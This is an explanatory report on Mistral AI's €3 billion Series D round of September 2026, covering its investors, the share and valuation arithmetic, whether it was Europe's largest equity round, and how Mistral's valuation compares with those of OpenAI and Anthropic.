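# Mistral's €3 billion funding round and its valuation gap with OpenAI and Anthropic

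## What is Mistral, and what did it announce in September 2026?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds artificial intelligence models and sells them, with related services, mainly to businesses and governments. On 8 September 2026 it announced that it had raised €3 billion by selling shares to investors. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* says the sale valued the company at more than €21 billion and was the largest equity fundraising ever completed by a European technology company. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts the valuation at €21.3 billion.

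Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones and memory chips, led the round. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money, and Journal du Net reports that Samsung made the largest investment. The co-leads were the Scaleup Europe Fund, launched by the European Commission and managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, and PSG Equity, a private equity firm that backs software companies and already owned Mistral shares. The final valuation was slightly above what the press had expected. In June, *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of talks at about €20 billion, with a warning that strong demand could push the figure up.

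Besides Samsung, the industrial investors in the round include ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, the American chip designer Nvidia and the venture arm of the software company Salesforce. State money came from Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and through the Scaleup Europe Fund. The financial investors include banks such as BNP Paribas and Belfius, asset managers such as BlackRock and Carmignac, and the private equity firm Advent. The American venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), General Catalyst and Lightspeed, which have backed Mistral since its first year or two, invested again. According to Journal du Net, half of the new money is European. Microsoft, which had agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure, did not invest in the round.

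Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, describe Samsung as a first-time investor. That is true of Samsung Electronics, but another company in the group, Samsung Venture Investment, backed an earlier round, according to SiliconANGLE's *French open-source AI model startup Mistral AI raises $640M at $6B valuation* (2024).

### The company

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. InforCapital's company profile, *Mistral AI*, dates the founding to April. All three were AI researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind or Meta. Mensch, now the chief executive, and Lample had studied in the same year group at the École Polytechnique, and Lacroix had studied at the École Normale Supérieure (École Polytechnique, 2025).

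Their main product is the large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What a model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, when specialised chips process enormous quantities of text. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's own service or an authorised partner's. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published so that anyone can download and run it, even if the training data and code stay private. Mistral became known for its open-weight models, though it also sells proprietary ones.

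Compute is the chips and data centres used to train AI models and to run them. The industry often measures it in megawatts of electrical power. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of compute. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, needs its own chips long after training has ended.

The Samsung deal shows why it matters to a buyer whether a model is open or closed. Samsung wants to use Mistral's technology on data from its chip factories without that data leaving its premises. With a closed model, each query would normally go to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. If Samsung has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines ("on-premises") and continue training it on its own data. A developer can also license proprietary weights to a single customer for this, so the weights don't have to be published,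 but published weights let a customer try all this without asking the developer.

Mistral now sells more than models. Lepke, Braun and colleagues, explaining EQT's investment, describe engineers who work within a customer's teams, connect the models to existing systems and adapt them to the customer's data. They also describe a data-centre business. This is an investor's sales pitch, but other accounts broadly agree with it. Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mistral had found it harder to keep pace in recent months and was moving away from solely developing models that compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and the bank HSBC. It presents its products and services together as "sovereign AI", meaning roughly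 AI that a state or an organisation can use without a foreign government or single supplier being able to cut it off, read its data or dictate its terms.

### Five rounds in just over three years

In an equity round, a company sells shares to investors. It never has to repay the money, but its existing owners end up with a smaller fraction of the company. If the company borrowed instead, the owners would keep their fractions, but it would owe the money with interest. Private companies label their successive rounds seed, Series A, Series B and so on.

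Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, lists the date and amount of every round. The Series A and B valuations come from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI’s €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023) and *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024). The Series C valuation comes from Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

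| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed | – |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz | €2 billion |
| Series B | June 2024 | about €600 million | General Catalyst, DST Global | €5.8 billion |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML | €11.7 billion |
| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics | above €21 billion |

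These rounds add up to about €5.8 billion, slightly more than half of which Mistral raised in September 2026. Nearly all of the total is equity, but OODA Loop's *Paris-based AI startup Mistral AI raises $640M* (2024) describes the Series B as a mix of equity and debt.

### What the price means

The €21 billion figure is a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the €3 billion investors put in during the round. Their pre-money valuation, which is what they thought Mistral was worth before they invested, was about €18 billion.

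The €21 billion valuation is the price of one share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid. Investors in rounds like this commonly receive rights that founders' and employees' shares lack, such as getting their money back first if someone buys the company at a low price. Applying the investors' price to every share therefore tends to overstate the company's value. Mistral did not mention any such rights in its announcement.

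Suppose, for illustration, that Mistral had 117 million shares after the Series C, each worth €100, which gives the €11.7 billion in the table. If the number of shares stayed the same until the Series D, a pre-money value of €18 billion makes each share worth about €154. To raise €3 billion at that price, Mistral has to issue 19.5 million new shares. That brings the total to 136.5 million shares worth €21 billion, and the new shares make up 14.3% of the company.

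A share held since the Series C therefore rose in value from €100 to €154, or by 54%. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the valuation had "nearly doubled in a year", and Dina used similar words in June. The phrase is a fair description of the post-money valuation, which rose by about 80% from one round to the next. But €3 billion of that €9.3 billion increase is the new investors' cash, so existing shareholders gained only the remaining €6.3 billion.

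ASML, for example, paid €1.3 billion in the Series C for a stake of about 11% (ASML, 2025). That percentage is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees who hold options. At the new price, ASML's Series C shares are worth about €2 billion and make up about 9.5% of the company. ASML also bought shares in the Series D, so its total stake is larger than 9.5%, but it has not disclosed by how much.

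These sums rest on two assumptions. The first is that all the shares in the Series D were primary, meaning that Mistral issued new shares and received the money for them. Many late rounds also include secondary shares, which founders, employees or early investors sell for their own gain. If, say, €500 million of the €3 billion had gone to existing holders, Mistral would have received only €2.5 billion, the pre-money value would be €18.5 billion, and the gain per share would be 58%. No such sale appears in Mistral's announcement, Orrick's notice or the press coverage of the round. Mistral also says that it "raised" the full €3 billion and describes how it will use the money. This suggests that the round was all primary, though neither Mistral nor Orrick says so outright.

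The second assumption, that Mistral issued no other shares between the two rounds, is less certain. PSG Equity (2025) announced in October 2025 that it was investing alongside other new investors "as part of the recently announced Series C round", a month after the round's headline figures came out. Their money may be part of the €1.7 billion or additional to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that Mistral was buying Koyeb, a 16-person company, and buyers often pay for start-ups partly in shares. If Mistral had issued an extra 5% of its shares, the gain would shrink from 54% to about 47%. Using Journal du Net's €21.3 billion instead of €21 billion would raise it to 56%. The public figures allow little more precision than a gain of roughly half.

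By the same method, the value of a share rose roughly 160% in the six months between Series A and Series B. It rose 72% in the fifteen months between Series B and Series C, or about 55% a year. The latest rise was 54% in twelve months, so the value of a share has grown at nearly the same pace since mid-2024.

### What the company earns

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Reuters that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts in force at a given moment. A fast-growing company's ARR at the end of a year is much higher than the revenue it booked during that year. For example, a firm whose contracts grow steadily from $400 million a year in January to $1 billion a year in December would end the year with $1 billion of ARR but would have booked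 only about $700 million of revenue.

Journalists easily confuse ARR with revenue. Journal du Net reports that Mistral is aiming for €1 billion of revenue in the 2026 financial year. That would be a much stronger claim than Bergqvist's $1 billion of ARR by year-end, and the euro is worth about 16% more than the dollar. Bergqvist's version is safer, because The French Tech Journal reports that Mensch gave CNBC the same target and said he expected to beat it.

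AI companies often quote run-rate revenue as well, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For example, €50 million in one month becomes a run rate of €600 million. Unlike ARR, it can include one-off work, such as an engineering project, and a busy month inflates it. Investors divide the valuation by one of these yearly figures to get a revenue multiple. Mistral's valuation is about $24 billion at the exchange rate in the Reuters report, or 24 times the ARR that the company hoped to reach by December. The multiple would be higher on its actual ARR in September.

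### What Samsung and ASML want

Both chip companies signed contracts to use Mistral's technology alongside their investments. Samsung (2026) announced that it would bring Mistral's services, including its flagship model Mistral Large, into its semiconductor business and build customised models there. The first uses it names are finding defects and tuning factory equipment. Samsung aims to speed up development and stabilise its yield, the share of working chips on each silicon wafer. As circuits get smaller, more steps can go wrong, and factories produce more data than engineers can readily review.

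Samsung's chip division works with many technologies that South Korean law protects as "national core technology", so it can hardly feed designs, process settings and yields into an outside AI service (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*). This had kept AI out of some of the division's most important work. A supplier that is good at on-premises models solves this problem for Samsung, whether or not its models are the best available.

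Samsung also sells memory chips, which Mistral needs for its data centres. In April 2026 Mensch visited Samsung's Hwaseong campus and met the head of the chip division, Jeon Young-hyun. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (2026) reports, citing industry sources, that the two discussed chip supply, at a time when memory was scarce. Samsung's September statement on the investment mentions no supply agreement, and 박 writes only that Mistral could become a customer. Samsung had already become a memory partner for OpenAI's data-centre project Stargate in October 2025 and invested in Anthropic in May 2026. Its stake in Mistral looks like part of a wider effort to build ties with every AI company that may one day buy a lot of chips.

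Samsung did not disclose how much it paid, according to MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026). In July, Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*, citing the Financial Times, gave a figure of about €1 billion. That would buy a little under 5% of Mistral at the final valuation, but the figure dates from the negotiations.

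ASML's reasons a year earlier were much the same. It wanted to explore AI models in its products, research and operations to bring better machines to market sooner. It also received an advisory seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which went to ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen.

Mensch told the Financial Times that Samsung's money was "another validation" of Mistral's usefulness in advanced manufacturing. There is some support for this. ASML bought more shares after a year of seeing the technology at work, and two companies with such demanding factories are unlikely to use software they think useless. But a customer that owns part of its supplier has a second reason to sign a contract, because its orders raise the value of its own shares. Orders from companies with no stake, such as Airbus, are clearer evidence of demand.

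Investors will eventually need a way to sell their shares, usually through a stock market listing. A listing would also replace a price negotiated with a few buyers with one that the market sets every day. Bergqvist told Reuters that a listing was always an option, but that its timing was "still up in the air" and the company was not discussing one.

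## Was it the largest equity round ever by a European technology company?

The round was probably the largest ever by a privately owned European technology company selling new shares for cash. Ericsson, a listed company, raised more in 2002.

Mistral AI called the Series D "the largest equity fundraising round ever completed by a European technology company". In the Reuters story by Landauro and Howcroft, Mistral makes the narrower claim that it was the biggest such round by a "privately owned" European technology firm, meaning one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Journalists have used the two claims interchangeably. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* has "Europe's largest tech equity round" in its headline and "Europe's biggest private technology round" further down.

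Whether Mistral holds the record depends on four choices:

- Private or listed companies. A listed company can sell shares to the whole stock market at once, so the biggest listed deals are larger than the biggest private ones.
- New or existing shares. Only primary shares bring the company money, and some of the largest deals were partly or wholly secondary.
- Equity or debt. Lenders will often put far more into a factory or data centre than shareholders will, and many headlines add the two together.
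- What counts as European, and as technology. Some large candidates have foreign owners, and others make steel or batteries.

### Share sales by private companies

The closest private rival is Revolut, the London-based banking app. The *2025 Annual European Venture Report* (Rajan, 2026), from the American data company PitchBook, lists Revolut's November 2025 round at €2.59 billion and ranks it the largest European venture deal of that year. That is about €400 million less than Mistral's round, and Revolut itself received less than the full €2.59 billion because the round involved a sale of existing shares.

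Rajan also lists an €859 million Revolut deal dated 30 August 2025, but Revolut probably did not raise more than Mistral, even if its two deals are counted as one round. Together they come to €3.45 billion. However, Revolut was letting its employees sell shares that summer, and the August deal was probably that sale, in which case it brought the company no money. Revolut would overtake Mistral only if new shares made up more than €3 billion of the combined total, which is unlikely.

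In March 2026 Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, raised $2 billion in its Series C and called it a European record too. *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) converts the sum to €1.7 billion. If Nscale held the record for new money in March, Mistral broke it six months later. Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company set up by Google's parent, Alphabet, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, or about €1.8 billion.

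Northvolt, the Swedish battery maker, is an older candidate. In June 2021 it sold $2.75 billion of new shares (about €2.3 billion at the time) to pension funds, Volkswagen and others.

Two deals that look at least as large as Mistral's were of a different kind. In early 2022, the sports-streaming company DAZN announced a $4.3 billion (about €3.8 billion) recapitalisation. Its owner, Len Blavatnik's Access Industries, had funded its losses for years, and the deal largely turned that funding into shares. This cleared DAZN's balance sheet, but most of the money had already gone into the company.

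The other is a €3.0 billion deal at Visma, a Norwegian business-software group owned by private equity funds. Some of Visma's owners appear to have sold existing shares to other owners and to new investors, which is how ownership of Visma has usually changed hands. This is the least certain verdict among the private cases. If Visma had issued all of those shares itself, the deal would have tied with Mistral's round.

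Changing the definition of Europe does not affect the private ranking. PitchBook counts Israel as part of Europe and lists Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, under Malta. Binance's €1.9 billion round of March 2025 therefore ranks second in Rajan's list for that year, but is well below €3 billion.

### Loans, and loans that turn into shares

Several European industrial start-ups have announced larger packages than Mistral's, but most of the money was debt. Northvolt arranged $5 billion of loans in January 2024 to expand its factory in northern Sweden. In the same month Stegra, which is building a hydrogen-powered steel plant, signed for more than €4 billion of debt. It also added about €300 million of equity, after raising €1.5 billion of equity a few months earlier. Automotive Cells Company (ACC), a battery venture of Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, announced €4.4 billion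 in February 2024, mainly in bank loans. None of these deals raised as much equity as Mistral's round, and it is debatable whether a steelmaker is a technology company.

Debt and equity figures also measure different things. A company that sells €3 billion of shares normally receives €3 billion, whereas the figure for a loan package is often the most the company may borrow as it builds. PitchBook recorded a €1.19 billion debt deal for Nscale in February 2026. Yet Nscale's total debt was only $137.4 million at the end of June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

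The hardest case to classify also involves Nscale. On 25 September 2026, less than three weeks after Mistral's announcement, Nscale (2026) said it had raised $3.36 billion through "convertible loan notes". A convertible note is a loan that the lender gets back in shares rather than cash if a specified event takes place, in this case Nscale's planned listing in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* that the notes will then become ordinary shares, or non-voting shares for Nvidia, at a discount of more than 10% to the listing price.

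Nscale's $3.36 billion in notes is about €2.9 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used for the Mistral story, slightly less than Mistral's €3 billion round. The notes are also debt rather than equity until Nscale lists. Nscale's total debt jumped to $5.5 billion by 30 September, which probably includes the notes issued by then. Part of the money was still to come when Nscale announced the deal. Stanciuc reports that $1 billion from Nvidia was due only in mid-November.

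At the early September rate of $1.16 to the euro, Nscale's $3.36 billion was worth slightly less than €3 billion. If the euro were worth less than $1.12, Nscale's total would exceed €3 billion, and Mistral's would be the larger equity round only because the notes are not yet shares.

### Share sales by listed companies

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone networks, is an apparent counterexample to Mistral's unqualified wording. It was losing money after the telecoms crash, and in the summer of 2002 it held a rights issue, in which a listed company offers new shares to its existing shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Ericsson offered one new share for each share held, at SEK 3.80, and sold about 7.9 billion of them, raising about SEK 30 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, about SEK 9.2 to the euro, that was roughly €3.3 billion before fees and still more than €3 billion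 after them. Adjusted for inflation, the sum would be above €5 billion today.

Ericsson meets every condition in Mistral's sentence because it is a European technology company that sold new shares for cash. The only defence of the claim is that people in venture capital normally use the word "round" for private companies. A reader from that business might assume the claim covers only private companies, but a general reader would not.

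ASML, now a Mistral shareholder, is a second counterexample. In 2012 three of its customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought newly issued ASML shares for about €3.85 billion in total to speed up its work on the next generation of chip-printing machines. It is a weaker counterexample because ASML passed the money on to its other shareholders, and because the three purchases could count as separate deals, the largest being Intel's at about €2.5 billion.

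Arm's is the best-known large flotation of a European technology company in recent years, but it does not count against Mistral because Arm raised no money from it. SoftBank, the chip designer's Japanese owner, sold all of the shares on offer when the Cambridge-based company listed on Nasdaq in September 2023. Investors paid $4.87 billion in the main offering, about €4.5 billion at the time, and slightly more once the banks had used their option to sell extra shares.

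A looser definition of technology would include France Télécom, now Orange, which raised far more than Ericsson in a €15 billion rights issue in 2003. Few people would call a telephone operator a technology company in the sense Mistral means, but stock-market indices and databases vary in how they define the sector.

| Company | Date | Amount | Type | Does it beat Mistral's €3.0 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
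| Ericsson | 2002 | about €3.3 billion | New shares, listed company | Yes, if listed companies count |
| ASML | 2012 | about €3.85 billion | New shares, listed company; cash passed on to other shareholders | Arguably, if listed companies count |
| Northvolt | June 2021 | about €2.3 billion | New shares, private company | No |
| DAZN | Early 2022 | about €3.8 billion | Mostly earlier funding turned into shares | No, little of it was new money |
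| Arm | September 2023 | about €4.5 billion | Existing shares, sold by SoftBank | No, Arm received nothing |
| Visma | – | €3.0 billion | Apparently existing shares | No, if that is right |
| Northvolt | January 2024 | $5 billion | Debt | No |
| Stegra | January 2024 | more than €4 billion | Debt, plus about €300 million of equity | No |
| ACC | February 2024 | €4.4 billion | Mainly debt | No |
| Revolut | November 2025 | €2.6 billion | Private company; partly existing shares | No |
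| Nscale | March 2026 | €1.7 billion | Equity, private company | No |
| Isomorphic Labs | 2026 | about €1.8 billion | Equity, private company | No |
| Nscale | September 2026 | about €2.9 billion | Convertible notes | No, and not yet shares |

### Why the databases disagree

The answer may depend on the database, because the companies that track funding count different things. For example, Tech.eu's *September 2025's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2025) lists Mistral's previous round, the Series C, at the announced €1.7 billion, but PitchBook lists it at €1.3 billion.

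PitchBook's lower figure probably includes only the €1.3 billion from ASML, the lead investor, and leaves out the other €400 million. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Europe* gives $1.5 billion, about €1.3 billion at the exchange rate of the time, but this is not independent support for the lower figure because KPMG's series relies on PitchBook's data.

An error of this kind could change which company holds the record. Press reports during the negotiations put Samsung's part of the Series D at about €1 billion. If a database logged only that part, Mistral would rank below Nscale, Isomorphic Labs and Revolut.

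Counting debt causes larger distortions. In January 2026 Cloover, a German company that finances home energy systems, announced more than €1 billion in funding. Rajan and Allaway rank it fourth among the quarter's venture capital deals, at €1,044.5 million, but note that only €22 million was equity. They also list the €1,026 million loan in a separate table of venture debt. Reading the first table as a ranking of equity rounds would overstate Cloover's equity almost fiftyfold.

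Tech.eu, a news site that runs its own funding database, labels each deal by type but ranks all types together. Its *European startup funding Q1 2026* lists €2.8 billion for InPost, a Polish parcel locker operator, first under the label "Other", followed by Nscale's Series C and two loans. *European startup funding Q3 2026* ranks Mistral's €3.0 billion first among all deals, including debt.

The choice still affects which country and sector lead. Tech.eu counts €19 billion of equity in the third quarter, with Germany the leading country and AI the leading sector. For September alone, Tech.eu's *September 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026) ranks the UK and cloud computing first, even though Mistral's round fell in that month. This is probably because of Nscale's borrowing. Besides the convertible notes, Nscale had closed a $3 billion debt package, which Tech.eu's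 *European tech weekly recap* (2026) of 7 September listed first among the week's "funding deals".

Dealroom, a Dutch data company whose figures European governments and investors often quote, leaves loans, grants and sales of existing shares out of its standard venture capital totals. That makes it a better guide to this record than a list that includes them, provided it has recorded each deal correctly.

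PitchBook's figures also depend on timing. They leave out deals that companies have announced but not closed, such as Seamless Therapeutics' €955 million deal in early 2026. PitchBook revises past figures as information comes in. Its total for European venture deals in 2025 rose from €66.2 billion in January 2026 to €68.8 billion in April, and that €2.6 billion increase is as large as Revolut's whole November round.

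### Has anyone raised more since?

Apart from Nscale's notes, no obvious challenger had emerged by early December 2026. European funding fell sharply in October, according to Tech.eu's *October 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026). Tech.eu's *November 2026's top 10 European tech deals you need to know about* (2026) reports that funding nearly doubled in November, to €11.9 billion, and that healthtech took the largest share.

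One week in November leaves some doubt. Tech.eu's *European tech weekly recap* (2026) of 23 November counted more than €6 billion across some 65 deals, about €4 billion more than the recaps of 16 November (€2.3 billion) and 7 December (€1.7 billion). One very large deal or several smaller ones could account for the difference. The weekly figure probably includes loans too, since Tech.eu's monthly totals for the third quarter add up to roughly its combined figure for equity and debt. Only an equity round of more than €3 billion would displace Mistral's, and the totals alone cannot rule one out.

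Nscale's planned listing is the next known challenge to Mistral's claim. Stanciuc reports that Nscale may raise as much as $3 billion in the listing, when its notes would also convert into shares. Together, the new shares would be worth about €5.5 billion, exceeding Mistral's round by a wider margin than Ericsson's did and further weakening the unqualified claim. The narrower claim would arguably survive because Nscale would then be a listed company. On 13 November, Nscale was still preparing to list.

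The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Mistral's: in September 2026 the company completed what was probably the largest sale of new shares for cash by a privately owned European technology company up to that time.

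## How large is the valuation gap with OpenAI and Anthropic?

When Mistral announced its record round in September 2026, the latest valuation of ChatGPT maker OpenAI was about 35 times Mistral's, and that of Claude maker Anthropic was about 40 times. By early December, the multiples were roughly 51 for OpenAI and 89 for Anthropic. Both American companies had sold shares at much higher prices in November, and by 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price, after briefly falling below it.

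### The American valuations

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of it, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI two months later. In February it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026). On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that $15 billion of this was investment that Amazon and other large cloud companies had already promised.

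These were the valuations that Landauro and Howcroft compared with Mistral's in September. They also wrote that both companies planned to list in 2026, but only Anthropic has done so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not list that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and it went back to private investors. In early November it received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, adds that up to $9 billion more could follow and that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, supported the reported price, saying that the round was still open and that it valued the company at almost one and a half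 times the March figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026).

Anthropic went public later the same month. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, but closed at $97.17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the closing valuation at about $1.75 trillion.

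Other outlets reported a far lower value for the same close. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gives slightly more. The reports agree on the share price, so they must differ on the number of shares. At $97 each, $1.3 trillion implies about 13.4 billion shares and $1.75 trillion about 18 billion. The lower count probably leaves out shares that Anthropic may still have to issue.

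The higher figure is more comparable to Mistral's valuation, which seems to include such shares. In 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral on a fully diluted basis, and €1.3 billion is about 11% of the €11.7 billion valuation.

Anthropic's shares then fell as low as $73.85 before closing at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts them on 4 December at about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120.

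### Working out the ratios

At the exchange rate Reuters used ($1 = €0.8603), Mistral's €21 billion valuation equals $24.4 billion. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is 34.9 times Mistral's, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is 39.5 times Mistral's.

Adding 45% to the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price gives about $2.2 trillion for early December, or 89 times Mistral's valuation.

| Date (2026) | Company | Valuation | Where the price comes from | Multiple of Mistral's $24.4 billion |
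|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Private round | 35 |
| 28 May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Private round | 40 |
| Early November | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Private round, still open | 51 |
| 18 November | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Offer price in the flotation | 61 |
| 19 November | Anthropic | about $1.75 trillion | First market close | 72 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | about $1.9 trillion | Market close | 79 |
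| 4 December | Anthropic | about $2.2 trillion | Market price | 89 |

The last two rows assume that Anthropic's share count stayed the same after the flotation, but it may have risen slightly. The banks running the sale used their option to buy 147 million extra shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, and a group of partner companies bought about 313 million more in a separate sale. If the $1.5 trillion figure excludes all of these shares, the December ratio is about 91.

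The choice between the two press figures matters much more. Using the lower share count, Anthropic was worth 53 times as much as Mistral at the first close and about 66 times as much on 4 December. Mistral's valuation is less uncertain, and using Journal du Net's €21.3 billion instead of €21 billion lowers each of the two September ratios by less than one.

### The money raised

Mistral trailed OpenAI by about as much in money raised as in valuation, but its fundraising gap with Anthropic was only half as wide as its valuation gap. Mistral's €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) is 2.9% of OpenAI's March round and 5.4% of Anthropic's May round. The shares rise to 4% and 7% without Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI and the $15 billion that cloud companies had promised Anthropic earlier.

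Anthropic's flotation then raised far more than its May round. Most of the shares sold were new, and they raised about $92 billion for the company after the banks used their option to buy extra shares. Oreskovic reports that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the offer price. The total of about $118 billion is 34 times what Mistral raised.

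A round is a flow of money into a company over a short period, whereas a valuation is a price for the whole company at one moment. The two are linked by the fraction of the company that investors buy:

money raised = fraction sold × post-money valuation

OpenAI's valuation was 35 times Mistral's, and Anthropic's was 40 times Mistral's. Mistral sold a 14.3% stake in September (€3 billion out of €21 billion). OpenAI sold the same fraction in March ($122 billion out of $852 billion), so its round was also 35 times the size of Mistral's. Anthropic sold only 6.7% in May, so its round was 19 times the size of Mistral's.

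Anthropic's valuation is 277 times the size of Mistral's round, but that ratio isn't useful because it compares the price of all of Anthropic with the price of a seventh of Mistral.

### "Rounding error"

The French Tech Journal wrote that €3 billion "kinda feels like a rounding error" compared with the roughly $100 billion Anthropic had raised so far in 2026 and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The €3 billion is the amount Mistral had raised, not its valuation.

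Mistral raised about 3.5% as much as Anthropic and 2.9% as much as OpenAI. The comparison with Anthropic is fair because both sums are money raised. The comparison with OpenAI sets Mistral's round against OpenAI's valuation, which makes the share look like 0.4%.

Anthropic's February and May rounds total $95 billion. Rounding that to $100 billion would add $5 billion, which is more than Mistral raised. The two press figures for Anthropic's valuation at its first close differ by about $450 billion, or about 18 times Mistral's valuation.

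The Financial Times reported that the record round also showed how far Mistral is from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Raises $3.5 Billion for AI Research in Record EU Funding Round*. A blog post, *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* (2026), calculates that one Anthropic round equals about twenty Mistral rounds and that Anthropic is worth forty times as much as Mistral. It also cites a Crunchbase estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 43% of all the money invested in start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2026. Almost any other start-up's round would look negligible next to theirs.

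By French standards, €3 billion is a very large sum. French start-ups raised €3.1 billion in all of 2017, according to the French Tech Journal's tracker. Mistral's round took the 2026 total past €8 billion by early September, more than the €7.8 billion raised in all of 2025.

### What a private valuation measures

A private company's valuation is based on the price a few investors agree to pay for a small stake, and nobody has offered to buy the remaining shares at that price.

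The valuation gap between OpenAI and Mistral depends on which figure from OpenAI's negotiations is used. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) says the company first sought $1.4 trillion. OpenAI would have been worth 49 times as much as Mistral at the investors' opening figure of $1.2 trillion, and 61 times as much at $1.5 trillion.

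The price negotiated in one funding round can also change the value of many shares that nobody has sold. Amazon marked up its existing Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which cites Amazon's quarterly report. The May round is the most likely reason for the increase, which is twice Mistral's valuation.

Investors in private rounds often have the right to get their money back first, which pushes valuations up further. Suppose they pay €3 billion for a seventh of a company that later sells for €7 billion. Without that right they would get €1 billion, but they take €3 billion and the other shareholders divide the remaining €4 billion. Investors will pay more for shares with this protection, so the price they pay overstates the value of shares without it.

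*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, used the legal terms of 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion to estimate that those valuations were on average 48% above fair value. Mistral's terms are not public, and an average for American companies may not apply to it. But if its valuation were also 48% too high, Mistral would be worth about €14 billion, and Anthropic's value at its first close would be 106 times that.

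In September this problem partly cancelled out, because all three companies were private and their valuations were probably all somewhat inflated. It no longer cancels out for Anthropic. When a company lists, its preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones, so the market price is for a share without special protection. Comparing Anthropic's market value with Mistral's private valuation probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

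A market price is also better evidence because buyers and sellers can read the detailed accounts that a listed company has to publish. But it still comes from trading in a small part of the company. Anthropic's flotation put 1.127 billion shares on the market, about 6% of the total, close to the fraction it sold privately in May.

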